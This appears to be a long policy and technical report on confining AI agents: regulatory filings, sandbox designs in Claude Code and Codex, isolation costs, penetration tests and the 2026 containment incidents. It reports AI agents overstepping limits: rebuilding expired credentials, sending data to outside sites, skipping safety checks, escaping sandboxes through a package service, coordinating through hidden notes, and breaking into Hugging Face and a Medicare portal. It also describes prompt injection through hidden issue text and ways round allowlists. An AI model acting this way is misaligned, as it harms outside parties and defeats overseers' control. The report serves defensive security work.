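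His rule on approval would be more burdensome. Every email to a client is an externally facing action, so the bookkeeper would have to approve each one, even a note that an invoice has arrived. The reason for the rule is sound, as nobody can recall a sent message or a settled payment. But the kind of proxy the NCSC suggests, which holds only messages outside agreed limits, would probably be more practical.

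### The case for flexible guidance

TechNet asks for "risk-based, performance-defining guidelines" that specify the security results to achieve but not the technical means. An agent that drafts marketing copy poses different risks from one that can change a production database, and a single set of obligations would fit neither well. TechNet also warns that rigid or premature mandates could lock in today's methods before anyone knows which work best. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, similarly says that "blanket regulatory approaches" may hold back useful agents without meaningfully improving security (CCIA, 2026).

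TechNet cites aviation as a precedent, where regulators replaced uniform restrictions and individual waivers with rules that scale with risk and demonstrated safety. The example supports outcome-based requirements over prescriptive ones. It is much weaker support for voluntary guidance over binding rules, because aviation rules are binding. A regulator could accept all of TechNet's arguments for flexibility and still make the outcomes compulsory.

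Measuring results is the harder problem. TechNet suggests measuring robustness against prompt injection, among other results, but the scores depend heavily on who does the testing. The Frontier Model Forum calls prompt injection "a currently unsolved weakness" and asks CAISI to develop repeatable ways to measure resistance to it.

The Forum thanks CAISI for developing voluntary guidelines and does not argue against binding rules. Most of its letter covers four kinds of risk and a list of research needs. Wallsten and Oh Lam count the Forum among the filers that want at least one fixed enforcement layer outside the model. The letter itself is milder and calls for combining fixed controls with "dynamic, reasoning-based defenses".

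The worry about outdated mandates applies more to some of the four controls than to others. Sandboxes and allowlists are decades old, and a rule that an agent may not read its owner's other files is unlikely to become outdated soon, but a rule that names a particular technology could. Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, urged NIST to prefer virtual machines to containers. That may be good advice now, but a regulator who made it a rule would have to revise the rule if a better form of isolation appeared.

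Cost is a separate objection. ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned NIST that guidance written as if every company had the resources of a giant cloud provider could shut out small developers. This objection applies more to expensive requirements, such as frequent outside testing, than to a default setting that costs the vendor little.

### Unreliable agents without an attacker

Rabanser and colleagues address the danger that an uncompromised agent damages the systems it works on simply because it is unreliable. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. They measured four things:

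- consistency, meaning whether the agent behaves the same way each time
- robustness to faults and to changes in wording
- predictability, meaning whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail
- safety, meaning how much harm its failures cause

Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers illustrate inconsistency with an airline's customer service agent that approves three of five identical refund requests and refuses the other two. On open-ended tasks, the models got no better over 18 months at telling their likely successes from their likely failures. People cannot rely on an agent with this weakness to ask for help at the right moment, which supports the six agencies' advice that people rather than the agent should decide when an action needs approval. Later models may do better, though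 the researchers found that newer models are not always more reliable.

The filing distinguishes augmentation, where a person reviews the output before it takes effect, from automation, where the output is the final action. The researchers estimate that autonomous work in critical infrastructure would require between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability, which no agent came close to in March 2026. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent makes 1,000 payments a year. At 99% reliability about ten go wrong each year, at 99.9% about one, and at 99.999% about one in a century. An allowlist would not catch these mistakes, because the agent uses a permitted bank but sends the wrong amount. A payment limit would reduce the loss, and requiring approval would give the bookkeeper a chance to notice the mistake.

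Rabanser and colleagues recommend, as a best practice rather than a binding rule, reliability thresholds that an agent should meet before it leaves the sandbox. The thresholds would be higher for financial transactions than for an internal research assistant. They also recommend retesting agents regularly.

### A control overlay for agents

At NIST, the requested agent-specific version of existing controls would be a control overlay. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems in general. Many entries contain blanks, such as a time limit or a list of systems, which each organisation fills in. An overlay selects the entries that matter for one kind of system, fills in or adjusts them, and adds explanations. It can therefore turn the general catalogue into a fairly specific minimum without inventing new controls.

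Control SC-7(5), for example, requires an organisation to block network traffic by default and allow it only by exception. The organisation can choose whether to do this at the boundaries of its network or for particular systems. An overlay for single agents could name every agent's sandbox as such a system and require a separate list of exceptions for each task. That would put the bookkeeper's agent at level 2 of the NCSC's network scale. Email would stay open, so the overlay would need another control on what the agent may send.

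Federal agencies already have to use the catalogue for most of their systems, so an overlay for agents would probably apply to them first. A private company would have to follow it only if a contract or law required it.

Such an overlay does not yet exist, even in draft. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists single-agent and multi-agent systems among five "proposed use cases". NIST published a concept paper for the project in August 2025, but by 20 October 2026 it had posted an outline only for predictive AI, which produces forecasts or classifications and takes no actions. Siskind and colleagues had asked NIST in March to put the two agent overlays first and to publish interim guidance for agencies that could not wait. The project's new name follows an executive order of 29 September that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term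 for AI, according to Compton (2026), *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

NIST's other recent publications do not set a binding minimum. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), the draft taxonomy from November, supplies shared terms for future standards. The ten practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) are expressly voluntary.

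### Whose name goes in the log

Some controls need more than their blanks filled in. Siskind and colleagues point out that SP 800-53 assumes an organisation can attribute each logged action to a specific actor. Control AU-3, for example, requires audit records to establish what happened, when, where and who was involved. When the bookkeeper's agent sends the tax file, the mail service records the time, the message and the bookkeeper's account. Every field has an entry, but the record identifies the bookkeeper as the sender instead of the agent. Attribution is even harder when agents create other agents.

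An overlay could require the separate agent identity that the NCSC recommends, and link it to the person or company the agent acts for. The service the agent connects to would then have to authenticate the agent, by checking its identity, and authorise it, by deciding what it may do. TechNet describes the lack of common methods for this as one of the main barriers to secure adoption, because organisations often cannot tell who deployed an agent or whom it acts for. Filers generally regarded NIST's existing identity guidelines, SP 800-63, as the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

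NIST staff began a blog series on the subject in the summer. Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, argued on 27 August that agents need a strong identity foundation. Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed on 27 October with principles for designing such systems, but neither post is a standard.

Several filers proposed their own approach to agent identity as the foundation, and Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that the company whose design NIST adopts would gain a lasting advantage, while everyone else would have to build to that design. They name ACT as the only filer to directly raise the effect on small developers, but TechNet raises it too, objecting to "pay to play" schemes in which an agent needs a costly certificate or a place in a private registry before websites will accept it.

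### Bills in Congress and the indirect routes

Members of Congress have proposed going further than guidance, as the European Union did for connected products with its Cyber Resilience Act. The proposal closest to a minimum standard is the Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler. Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, describes it as creating security standards for companies to follow, which could mean either voluntary or compulsory standards. According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), the standards would help identify, monitor and shut down dangerous agents in government and corporate networks. These functions are closer to the British advice on logs and emergency stops than to the four core controls.

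Senators have proposed two other approaches. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports on a bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. The bill is close to Mallah's argument about incentives, since it penalises the harm and leaves companies to work out how to prevent it. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* describes Senator Mark Warner's plan for a federal registry of trusted agents, which would have to act in their users' interest, like fiduciaries. The security a registry adds depends on the evidence it requires before admitting an agent.

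Government purchasing is the only policy tool that both camps recommend. Mallah and Siskind et al. want minimum requirements in federal contracts. TechNet wants agencies to consider a vendor's security record when they buy, which would reward good security without setting a minimum.

Guidance can also become hard to ignore without a new law. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and insurers and procurement officials to require it. A vendor whose agent had paid the false invoice might then have to explain why it didn't follow the standard. For now, the vendor could reply that NIST has not published an overlay for agents.

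## Coding agents: running code in a sandbox

No binding standard for agents exists, so developers have had to decide for themselves how tightly to confine their agents. Coding agents are useful for examining those decisions because they run programs on their users' computers all day, and because Anthropic and OpenAI document the sandboxes of two well-known ones, Claude Code and Codex, in detail. Both products need a sandbox because the harness normally runs under the user's own account.

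### One command in Claude Code

Suppose a programmer on a Linux computer asks Claude Code to fix a date bug and run the project's tests. The project uses a software package that an attacker has tampered with. When the tests run, the package tries to read the programmer's SSH key, add a line to a startup file so that it runs again at every login, and send the key to a server. The programmer has turned the sandbox on, lets sandboxed commands run without a prompt and has left the other settings alone. According to Anthropic's documentation, the command would go through roughly these steps:

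1. The model returns a request to run `npm test`, the command that starts the tests. At this point the request is only text.
2. The harness compares that text with the programmer's permission rules. No rule forbids the command, so the harness goes ahead without asking.
3. The harness starts the command through bubblewrap, a Linux tool that gives a program a restricted view of the computer. The command can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, and it has no network connection of its own. Any program that the tests start has the same restrictions.
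4. The package tries to read the SSH key. A program cannot open a file by itself and has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory and devices. The kernel allows the request, because sandboxed commands may by default read almost the whole disk.
5. The package tries to write to the startup file. The kernel refuses, because the file is outside the two writable folders.
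6. The package tries to connect to the attacker's server and fails, because there is no route. The only way out is through a proxy that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. If the package tries the proxy, the proxy finds that the server is not on the list of allowed destinations, and Claude Code asks the programmer whether to permit it.
7. The harness passes the output and any error messages back to the model.

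The key has not reached the attacker, but if the package had printed it on the screen, step 7 would have sent it to the model's provider.

After a command fails in the sandbox, the model can also try to run it outside the sandbox. In the manual mode, Claude Code then shows the programmer a prompt marked "unsandboxed". In the mode that skips permission prompts, the command runs without one. A permission rule that already allows the command also approves the second attempt. Anthropic provides this option because some legitimate tools don't work in the sandbox, and one setting turns it off. While the option is on, a programmer who carelessly approves the prompt lets the command run without the kernel restrictions described in steps 5 and 6.

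### What the kernel enforces and what depends on the model

The kernel's refusal in step 5 does not depend on the model. It would be the same if the model had followed an injection, made a mistake or lacked information about startup files. An instruction in the prompt, such as "never change files outside the project", works only when the model follows it.

Permission rules fall between the two. The harness enforces them, so the model cannot simply ignore them, but the harness has to allow or block each command based on its text, before it runs. The text `npm test`, for example, does not show what a tampered package will do.

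Anthropic warns that a program may also be able to bypass the allowlist of destinations by disguising a forbidden destination as a permitted one. The kernel lets traffic leave only through the proxy, and the proxy controls where it may go. But the proxy relies on the server name that the program supplies, and by default it does not inspect the contents of encrypted connections.

A larger limitation is that the sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead. Local connectors, the programs that link the agent to other services, run with the user's full access. Hiding a folder from shell commands therefore does not hide it from the agent's own file reader. To put everything behind one boundary, the user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual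 machine or a separate sandbox tool that Anthropic publishes.

Code can also escape the controls by running before they take effect. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes three vulnerabilities that outsiders reported between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the simplest case, an attacker put a command in a project's settings file. Claude Code read that file at start-up, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder, so opening the project was enough to run the command. Claude Code now waits until the user has agreed before it reads the file.

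The same article describes a test that shows why the sandbox's default read access matters. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt contained instructions to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Training the model to resist injections was of little use because the instructions came from the user. The default sandbox would have let a shell command read the credentials, but the command could not have sent them to an unlisted address without approval.

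### Codex and the Windows problem

Codex uses much the same sandboxing tools as Claude Code on Macs and Linux. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox is on by default, commands have no network access until the user enables it, and commands can write only to the project folder and temporary directories. Some files in the project, including the version history, are read-only, so a command cannot quietly rewrite the record of earlier changes. Reading is largely unrestricted, as in Claude Code.

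Windows was harder because it has no ready-made sandboxing tool that suits a coding agent. Wiesen describes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* how OpenAI built one. When he joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command or let the agent do anything.

His first prototype limited writing quite effectively. It created a special identity for the sandbox, and Windows allowed a write only if both the real user and that identity had permission. The network block was much weaker. It changed the settings that programs normally read before connecting, directing them to a proxy that did not exist. This stopped Git and package installers, but a program that ignored those settings could still connect, and Wiesen describes the block as "advisory".

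OpenAI's current design runs the agent's commands under a separate Windows account, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from that account. This is less convenient because setting up the account requires an administrator's permission. An inspector who tested only with Git would have passed both this design and the earlier one, so a test of network isolation has to include a program that ignores voluntary restrictions.

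### Grades of isolation

The NCSC's scale for compute isolation runs from no separation to dedicated hardware. The table compares five grades that provide some separation, up to and including dedicated hardware.

| Grade | What it protects | What a flaw exposes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules on a process | Files and connections that the rules forbid | The rest of the user's account, or the whole computer if the flaw is in the kernel | Some ordinary tools stop working |
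| Container | The host's files and processes, which the program cannot see | The host and its other containers, because all of them share one kernel | Preparing and loading an image with the right software |
| WebAssembly, a format for programs that run inside another program | Everything that the surrounding program does not explicitly hand over | Whatever the surrounding program can reach | Developers have to rebuild tools for the format |
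| Virtual machine | The host, because the guest has its own kernel | The host, if the flaw is in the software that runs the virtual machine | Starting a second operating system and giving it memory |
| Separate hardware | Everything on the user's main computer | Whatever the two machines share over the network | Another machine to buy, update and supply with files |

A flaw matters less when the sandbox shares less with the host. Programs send the kernel many different requests, called system calls, and a bug in how the kernel handles any of them can break a container's isolation. The link between a virtual machine and its host is much narrower. But all five grades fail in the same way if the owner grants too much access. For example, a virtual machine protects very little of the owner's home folder if the entire folder is attached to it.

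Some products combine grades. The sandbox gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between a container and the host's kernel. Anthropic uses gVisor when Claude runs code on the company's servers for the chat service claude.ai.

### What isolation costs

Published measurements for agents cover different workloads, so they don't provide a ranking, but they give an idea of which delays a user would notice.

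Operating-system rules probably add the least delay, since there is nothing to load or start up. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a Linux tool of this kind, gives a startup time of less than 10 milliseconds as a design goal, not a measured result. The paper argues that containers and small virtual machines suit long-running services but are excessive for a Python command that finishes in 50 milliseconds.

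This lightweight grade of sandbox breaks some tools, according to Anthropic's troubleshooting documentation for Claude Code. Docker, which programmers use to run containers, does not work in the sandbox. Most database programs cannot connect even to an approved server, because they ignore the proxy. On Macs, Git fails over SSH, and the command-line tools for GitHub and Google Cloud may be unable to verify secure connections. The user can often exempt such a tool from the sandbox, but the tool then runs with full access. If it takes instructions from a project file, the agent can edit that file to control what runs outside the sandbox.

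For sandboxes that load prepared software, start-up is the main delay. An agent's next script might need any of thousands of packages. An image that contains all of them is slow to load, and a small one often lacks the right package. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) prepared a set of small images, each suited to a different part of the work. This made start-up 3 to 22 times faster than with existing methods, and whole runs 1.3 to 3.3 times faster. If the gain came entirely from start-up, the time saved had made up 23% to 70% of each run. That is a considerable burden for an agent that runs hundreds of short scripts, but the result suggests that better engineering can remove much of it.

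gVisor appears to slow most agents only modestly. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a health-care system in which gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Sequential file reads were about 20% to 40% slower, but the agents spent most of their time waiting for the model. A programmer compiling a large project would notice the slower reads more. *Sandlock* also mentions compatibility problems with build tools under gVisor.

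Being able to undo an agent's work takes extra time. A prototype in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) copies the project before a risky command and restores the copy if the command fails. With a 250-megabyte project, installing a package took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69. The paper reports the overhead as 14.5%, but those times imply 39%. Even so, a delay of under two seconds is worth accepting to be able to recover a damaged project. Restoring the copy does not undo the release of anything that has already left the computer.

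Virtual machines have drawbacks besides slowing agents down. Anthropic at first ran its office agent, Claude Cowork, entirely inside one on the user's computer. If the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product was unusable and Claude could not even help find the fault. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop outside, so that only the code the agent runs stays in the virtual machine. Corporate security teams also complained that the isolation prevented their monitoring software from observing Claude. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this falls short of live monitoring.

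OpenAI decided against running Codex in Microsoft's built-in Windows virtual machine because the agent needs the programmer's actual files and tools, not a clean desktop. The Home edition of Windows also lacks this virtual machine. Other developers think using a virtual machine is worth the trouble, and *SideKernel* (2026) presents a small one for coding agents on Macs.

### Which products have it on by default

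Many people never change a default, so a sandbox that they must switch on protects fewer of them. The main products differ considerably:

- **Codex on the user's computer:** on, with no network access for commands.
- **Codex in the cloud:** on, in containers that OpenAI runs. A setup phase can use the network and any secrets. The system then removes the secrets, and by default the agent works offline.
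- **Claude Code:** off until the user turns it on. It does not work directly on Windows, only in the Linux environment that Windows can host.
- **Claude Cowork:** on, with code running in a virtual machine.
- **OpenClaw**, an open-source personal assistant: off for the user's main session, as of February 2026.

By default, Claude Code continues without a sandbox if the sandbox cannot start, for example because a component is missing. A company can change this setting so that Claude Code does not start in that case, and can prevent its staff from loosening the rules. OpenAI partly does the same for its own staff, with a published configuration that requires Codex to work inside the sandbox and get approval before contacting unfamiliar domains.

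It is reasonable to switch the sandbox on for everyone because it reduces permission prompts, by 84% according to Anthropic, since routine commands no longer need approval. Programmers who use many of the tools it breaks, at least, have a reasonable case for leaving it off. Developers also seem to trust sandboxes more than they did. Codex used to offer a policy that required approval for any command that could change something, even if the sandbox already restricted it. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired this policy on 20 August, which makes the sandbox's own restrictions more important.

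*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu, 2026) surveyed 70 publicly available agent projects as of 23 March 2026. Hu used AI agents to search the code and documents, and people made the final classifications. A second review of 15 projects matched the first on 94% of the entries.

| Isolation | Share of projects | Audit trail | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | None | 40% |
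| Separate process | 45% | Basic logs | 35% |
| Container | 31% | Structured records | 20% |
| WebAssembly | 7% | Tamper-evident records | 5% |

The largest group is the hardest to interpret. Running a command in a separate process does not by itself stop it from reading the user's files. Kernel rules like those in Codex do restrict the command, but Hu's table has no separate row for them or for virtual machines. So between 17% and 62% of the projects may lack a real barrier around the user's files. The survey also gives a hobby project the same weight as a product with millions of users, so it describes what developers build rather than what most people run.

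Hu found that all projects with containers also had a system of rules for what the agent may do, compared with 23% of projects without containers. Developers who adopt one control seem more likely to adopt others, but the exact strength of the link is doubtful because Hu also reports that 89% of projects combine the two features, which is impossible if only 31% have containers.

The figures on audit trails are easier to interpret and perhaps more worrying. 40% of the projects had no security log for an owner to check after a suspected theft. Only 5% kept records designed to reveal later changes, and such records come close to the tamper-proof logs that the NCSC wants where feasible.

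### Two agents that testers broke into

A system can include a container that does little to isolate the code running in it. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two penetration tests that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025. In a penetration test, security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. Both targets were proprietary products, which one might expect to be more secure than hobby projects because companies review them before release.

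The first product fixed bugs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and discuss bugs in posts called issues. When a project's owner tagged an issue, the product copied the project, looked for the bug and proposed a fix. The testers acted as an outsider who could only write an issue. They could see the product's code, which saved time, but they believe a determined attacker could have managed without it.

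An issue contained hidden instructions that the web page did not display. The owner saw an ordinary bug report and tagged it, and the agent read the hidden text as well. The development team had treated the tag as consent to everything the agent did next, but the owner could hardly have consented to instructions they couldn't see.

The developers had also limited the agent to a list of apparently harmless commands and blocked some of their options. Several permitted commands have little-known features that start other programs, so the testers could run whatever they wanted. Any control that filters commands by their text has this weakness. The testers then connected from the container to their own server and found they could reach storage with copies of other projects. A kernel rule or firewall that blocked unlisted connections would have stopped that step, whichever command had started it.

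The second product was a platform on which customers built their own agents. One of its tools ran Python code that the model wrote. When the testers asked for code to open a remote connection, the model output a warning that it might be unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. Another tool let the testers run code without involving the model, so better training would not have prevented this.

Here, too, the code ran in a container with unrestricted outgoing connections. The testers found internal certificates and the addresses of internal services inside the container. Some files remained from earlier sessions, so one customer might see another's data.

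Monitoring that had been adequate for ordinary applications did not flag the agents' traffic in either case, because it came from trusted internal machines. Eykholt and colleagues recommend accounts with few rights, kernel-level restrictions, outgoing connections only to approved addresses, and clean containers without leftover secrets. Two products are a small sample, and the tests are more than a year old. Still, both products would have counted among the 31% with containers in Hu's survey, and both would have met a minimum standard that required only a container.

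### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in companies' cloud systems. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), Microsoft engineers Mehta and Agarwal explain why they rebuilt it after a year in use. They argue that people who must approve every meaningful action are still running the system "one click at a time", and that it would be better to restrict the agent's environment so firmly that many actions need no review.

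Four incidents led them to this view, and none involved an attacker:

- During a test, the agent's temporary access to GitHub expired. It read the harness's code, rebuilt the login procedure, persuaded a researcher to complete it and saved the new credentials.
- Asked to interpret a screenshot without a tool for reading images, the agent sent it to a free text-recognition website. The picture was a test image, but it could have held a customer's data.
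- The agent found a password in a customer's files, quoted it in a report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it.
- Before shutting down a virtual machine, the agent was supposed to make five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third. The agent recalled a similar case in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead.

The first two were possible because the harness and the agent's code shared one machine. Microsoft therefore moved the agent's code into a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly, and kept the harness outside. The agent can act freely inside the microVM, but it cannot see or change the software that controls it. It can contact only addresses that Microsoft has approved, so an attempt to send a picture to an unknown website now fails.

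Credentials also stay outside the microVM. When a tool inside it needs to log in, it receives a placeholder. A proxy at the boundary replaces the placeholder with a real credential, but only for one request, one destination and one approved operation, so a stolen placeholder is useless elsewhere. The proxy does not protect passwords that appear in ordinary data, as in the third incident. For those, Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from a tool's output before the model reads it.

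Microsoft also adjusts the agent's access to match that of the person using it. Someone who may only view a system cannot get the agent to change it, even if the agent has done so for an administrator. This prevents the confused deputy problem that the six cyber agencies describe, at least within Microsoft's own tools.

The fourth incident is the hardest for Microsoft's argument, because the agent had permission to shut the machine down and used the proper route, so no sandbox would have blocked it. Microsoft wants an independent program to assess each action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence for it is. Low-risk actions would go ahead and the rest would wait for a person. That program is unfinished, and for now, according to the article, the agent can read freely, every change needs a person's approval, and deletions are blocked. Microsoft's product documentation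 also describes an autonomous mode, so customers may be able to choose looser controls.

Restricting the environment has therefore replaced much less review than the article's title suggests. Microsoft gives no figures on incidents before and after the change, and it admits that it recently closed further gaps, including one that let the agent take a blocked action through a different tool. The redesign does seem well suited to the first two incidents, because it removes the means by which they happened and does not rely on the agent to behave better.

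### The bookkeeper's agent in a sandbox

The bookkeeper's agent also runs commands, such as renaming invoices or searching the disk, so a sandbox would help, but how much depends on settings that a bookkeeper is unlikely to know about. With Claude Code's default sandbox, the search in the original attack would still find the client's tax file, because commands can read nearly everything. To prevent this, the bookkeeper would have to block both shell commands and the agent's built-in file tools from reading outside the invoice folder.

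Claude Cowork's design suits this user better. Anthropic built it for office workers who cannot be expected to judge a shell command, and code in its virtual machine can access only the folders that the user selects. The bookkeeper could select only the invoice folder and let the agent add and change files there but not delete them. The search for the tax file would then find nothing, and a faulty script could damage the invoices but nothing else on the laptop.

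None of these grades of isolation protects the bookkeeper's mailbox, because the agent reaches it through a signed-in browser or a connector, and neither has to pass through the sandbox around its shell commands. The agent could forward a tax return from a client's email without saving the file to the laptop's disk.

Microsoft's proxy suggests that the limit would be better placed on the mail credential. The credential could let the agent read messages and write drafts but not send anything, like a bank login that can prepare payments but not release them. The tax return would then stay in the mailbox, though the bookkeeper would have to send every reply personally.

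## The 2026 containment incidents: what network isolation did and did not stop

Network isolation limits which services an agent can reach, while a restricted mail login limits what the bookkeeper's agent can do once it has reached the mailbox. In the summer of 2026, agents run by OpenAI and by a British government institute attacked outside systems that nobody had told them to touch. In two of the three main incidents, the agents had open internet access by design. In the third, they broke out of an environment that OpenAI had tried to close.

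### How to restrict an agent's connections

When a program contacts a website, it looks up the site's numerical address and asks the operating system to open a connection. A firewall can check each attempt against a list of rules. A firewall that denies by default blocks any connection that no rule permits, so the owner doesn't need to know an attacker's address in advance. However, it also breaks software updates, licence checks and anything else the owner forgot to permit, often with an error message that doesn't mention the firewall.

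Rules based on IP addresses work badly for the web because a large site has many addresses and changes them, and thousands of small sites may share one. Owners therefore usually send the agent's traffic through a proxy with an allowlist of domain names. The list is easy to read but needs upkeep. A web page may load its login form, pictures and payment button from three other domains, and it won't work properly until somebody adds them all. Allowing everything under a cloud company's domain reduces this upkeep but also lets the agent reach any space that strangers rent there.

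A list of domains also cannot distinguish reading a page from posting to it. Making that distinction requires a proxy that decrypts each request, checks it against rules for that service and encrypts it again for the destination. The owner has to make the agent's machine trust the proxy, and some programs will not connect through one. Somebody also has to revise the rules whenever a service changes its interface. The proxy handles every password and message in readable form, so an attacker who broke into it could read them.

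Full disconnection, the strictest level on the NCSC's network scale, needs no list. But the files and software in the sandbox go out of date, security updates don't arrive automatically, and the agent cannot do tasks that need live data, such as checking a bank balance.

### Why a permitted service can be a way out

An allowlist restricts only the agent's own connections. A permitted service handles the agent's requests with its own network access, which may be much wider than the agent's. For example, if the agent gives a web address to a permitted translation site, the site fetches the page itself, and the agent's firewall records only the connection to the translation site.

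Data can also get out through approved services that store what they receive. If the agent can write to a file-sharing site or a public code repository, other people can read what it wrote there. An agent's reach therefore includes whatever its approved services will fetch, store or forward. An owner can narrow this reach by letting the agent read but not write, giving each agent its own login, and restricting outgoing connections from any service the owner runs.

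### The British exercise: open access by design

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what attackers could do with advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers a July exercise in which agents had to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data, in a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, inside virtual machines that separated the agents from its other systems. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

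In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public notes and accounts on GitHub that later agents found and reused.

In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to try to get malicious code into an open-source project. It also sent real people messages and files to persuade them to run harmful code. A project maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful.

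No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems, so the sandbox was not the problem. AISI had not limited where the agents could connect or what they could do there, and it did not monitor the runs in real time. It had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. Errors in some task prompts led agents to believe they could not succeed by legitimate means, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

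A plain domain allowlist might not have prevented the most serious case, because the agent submitted its code to GitHub, which would quite possibly be on the list for agents that download tools. A proxy that allowed downloads from GitHub but blocked new accounts and submissions would have been a better fit. AISI is now building finer network controls into these exercises, which its other evaluations already had. Its staff will have to justify internet access each time. It is also adding live monitoring that can block actions outside the task, and extra checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

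### OpenAI and Hugging Face: a way out through the package service

OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents. Each training or evaluation run had its own container, and many containers had no internet access. Agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI let the containers use Artifactory, an internal service that downloaded packages from the internet for them. This arrangement is common and normally sensible, because the containers never have to contact public download sites directly.

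The first known attempt to misuse Artifactory came on 8 May. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open from inside the sandbox. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. Within days, other agents were leaving each other notes in Artifactory. They could do this without exploiting a flaw because OpenAI had given them a shared credential that let them write files. By late May, agents had found a flaw that gave them internet access.

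In July, agents got out again during a test of hacking skills, after OpenAI had closed the earlier routes. One agent first tried to connect directly, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. It then got online through the package service, which it was permitted to use and which had a previously unknown flaw and its own internet connection.

The agents searched Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets, for answers to their test. They ran code on 41 of the site's production server workers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

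OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes much of this to hopeless tasks. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed in their notes. Many agents already had an answer the grader would accept, but they carried on for days because they wrongly believed the grader also checked their method. Some agents read the notes and declined to take part, but this did not protect Hugging Face because others went ahead.

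OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. An internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the evaluation but advised that the run could continue. After the agents' activity crashed the package service on 4 July, OpenAI revoked credentials, blocked known weaknesses and rebuilt the service, but the leaders handling the outage did not realize that the agents were cooperating. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day.

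OpenAI has since separated risky work more strictly. It says that a break-in at one supporting service should no longer be enough to give an agent internet access. It also requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. OpenAI already had such monitors elsewhere, and estimates that its current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new security controls increase the computing needed for parts of training by about 20% on average. OpenAI told reporters that the controls were not a direct reaction to the breach.

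After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

### The Medicare portal

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the third case began when OpenAI researchers asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The task required internet access, so the agent did not have to escape a sandbox to go online. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 19 June it failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and then broke into a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia.

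The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. In September the Australian government also had no evidence of access to personal information, but it was still investigating.

A domain allowlist would have done little here, because a list of sources on Australian medical spending would very likely include the Medicare statistics portal, which publishes those figures. The agent had too much freedom in what it could send to the site. A proxy that allowed only ordinary page requests might have helped, but a public reporting tool also needs to accept queries, and it is difficult to tell a strange query from a hostile one.

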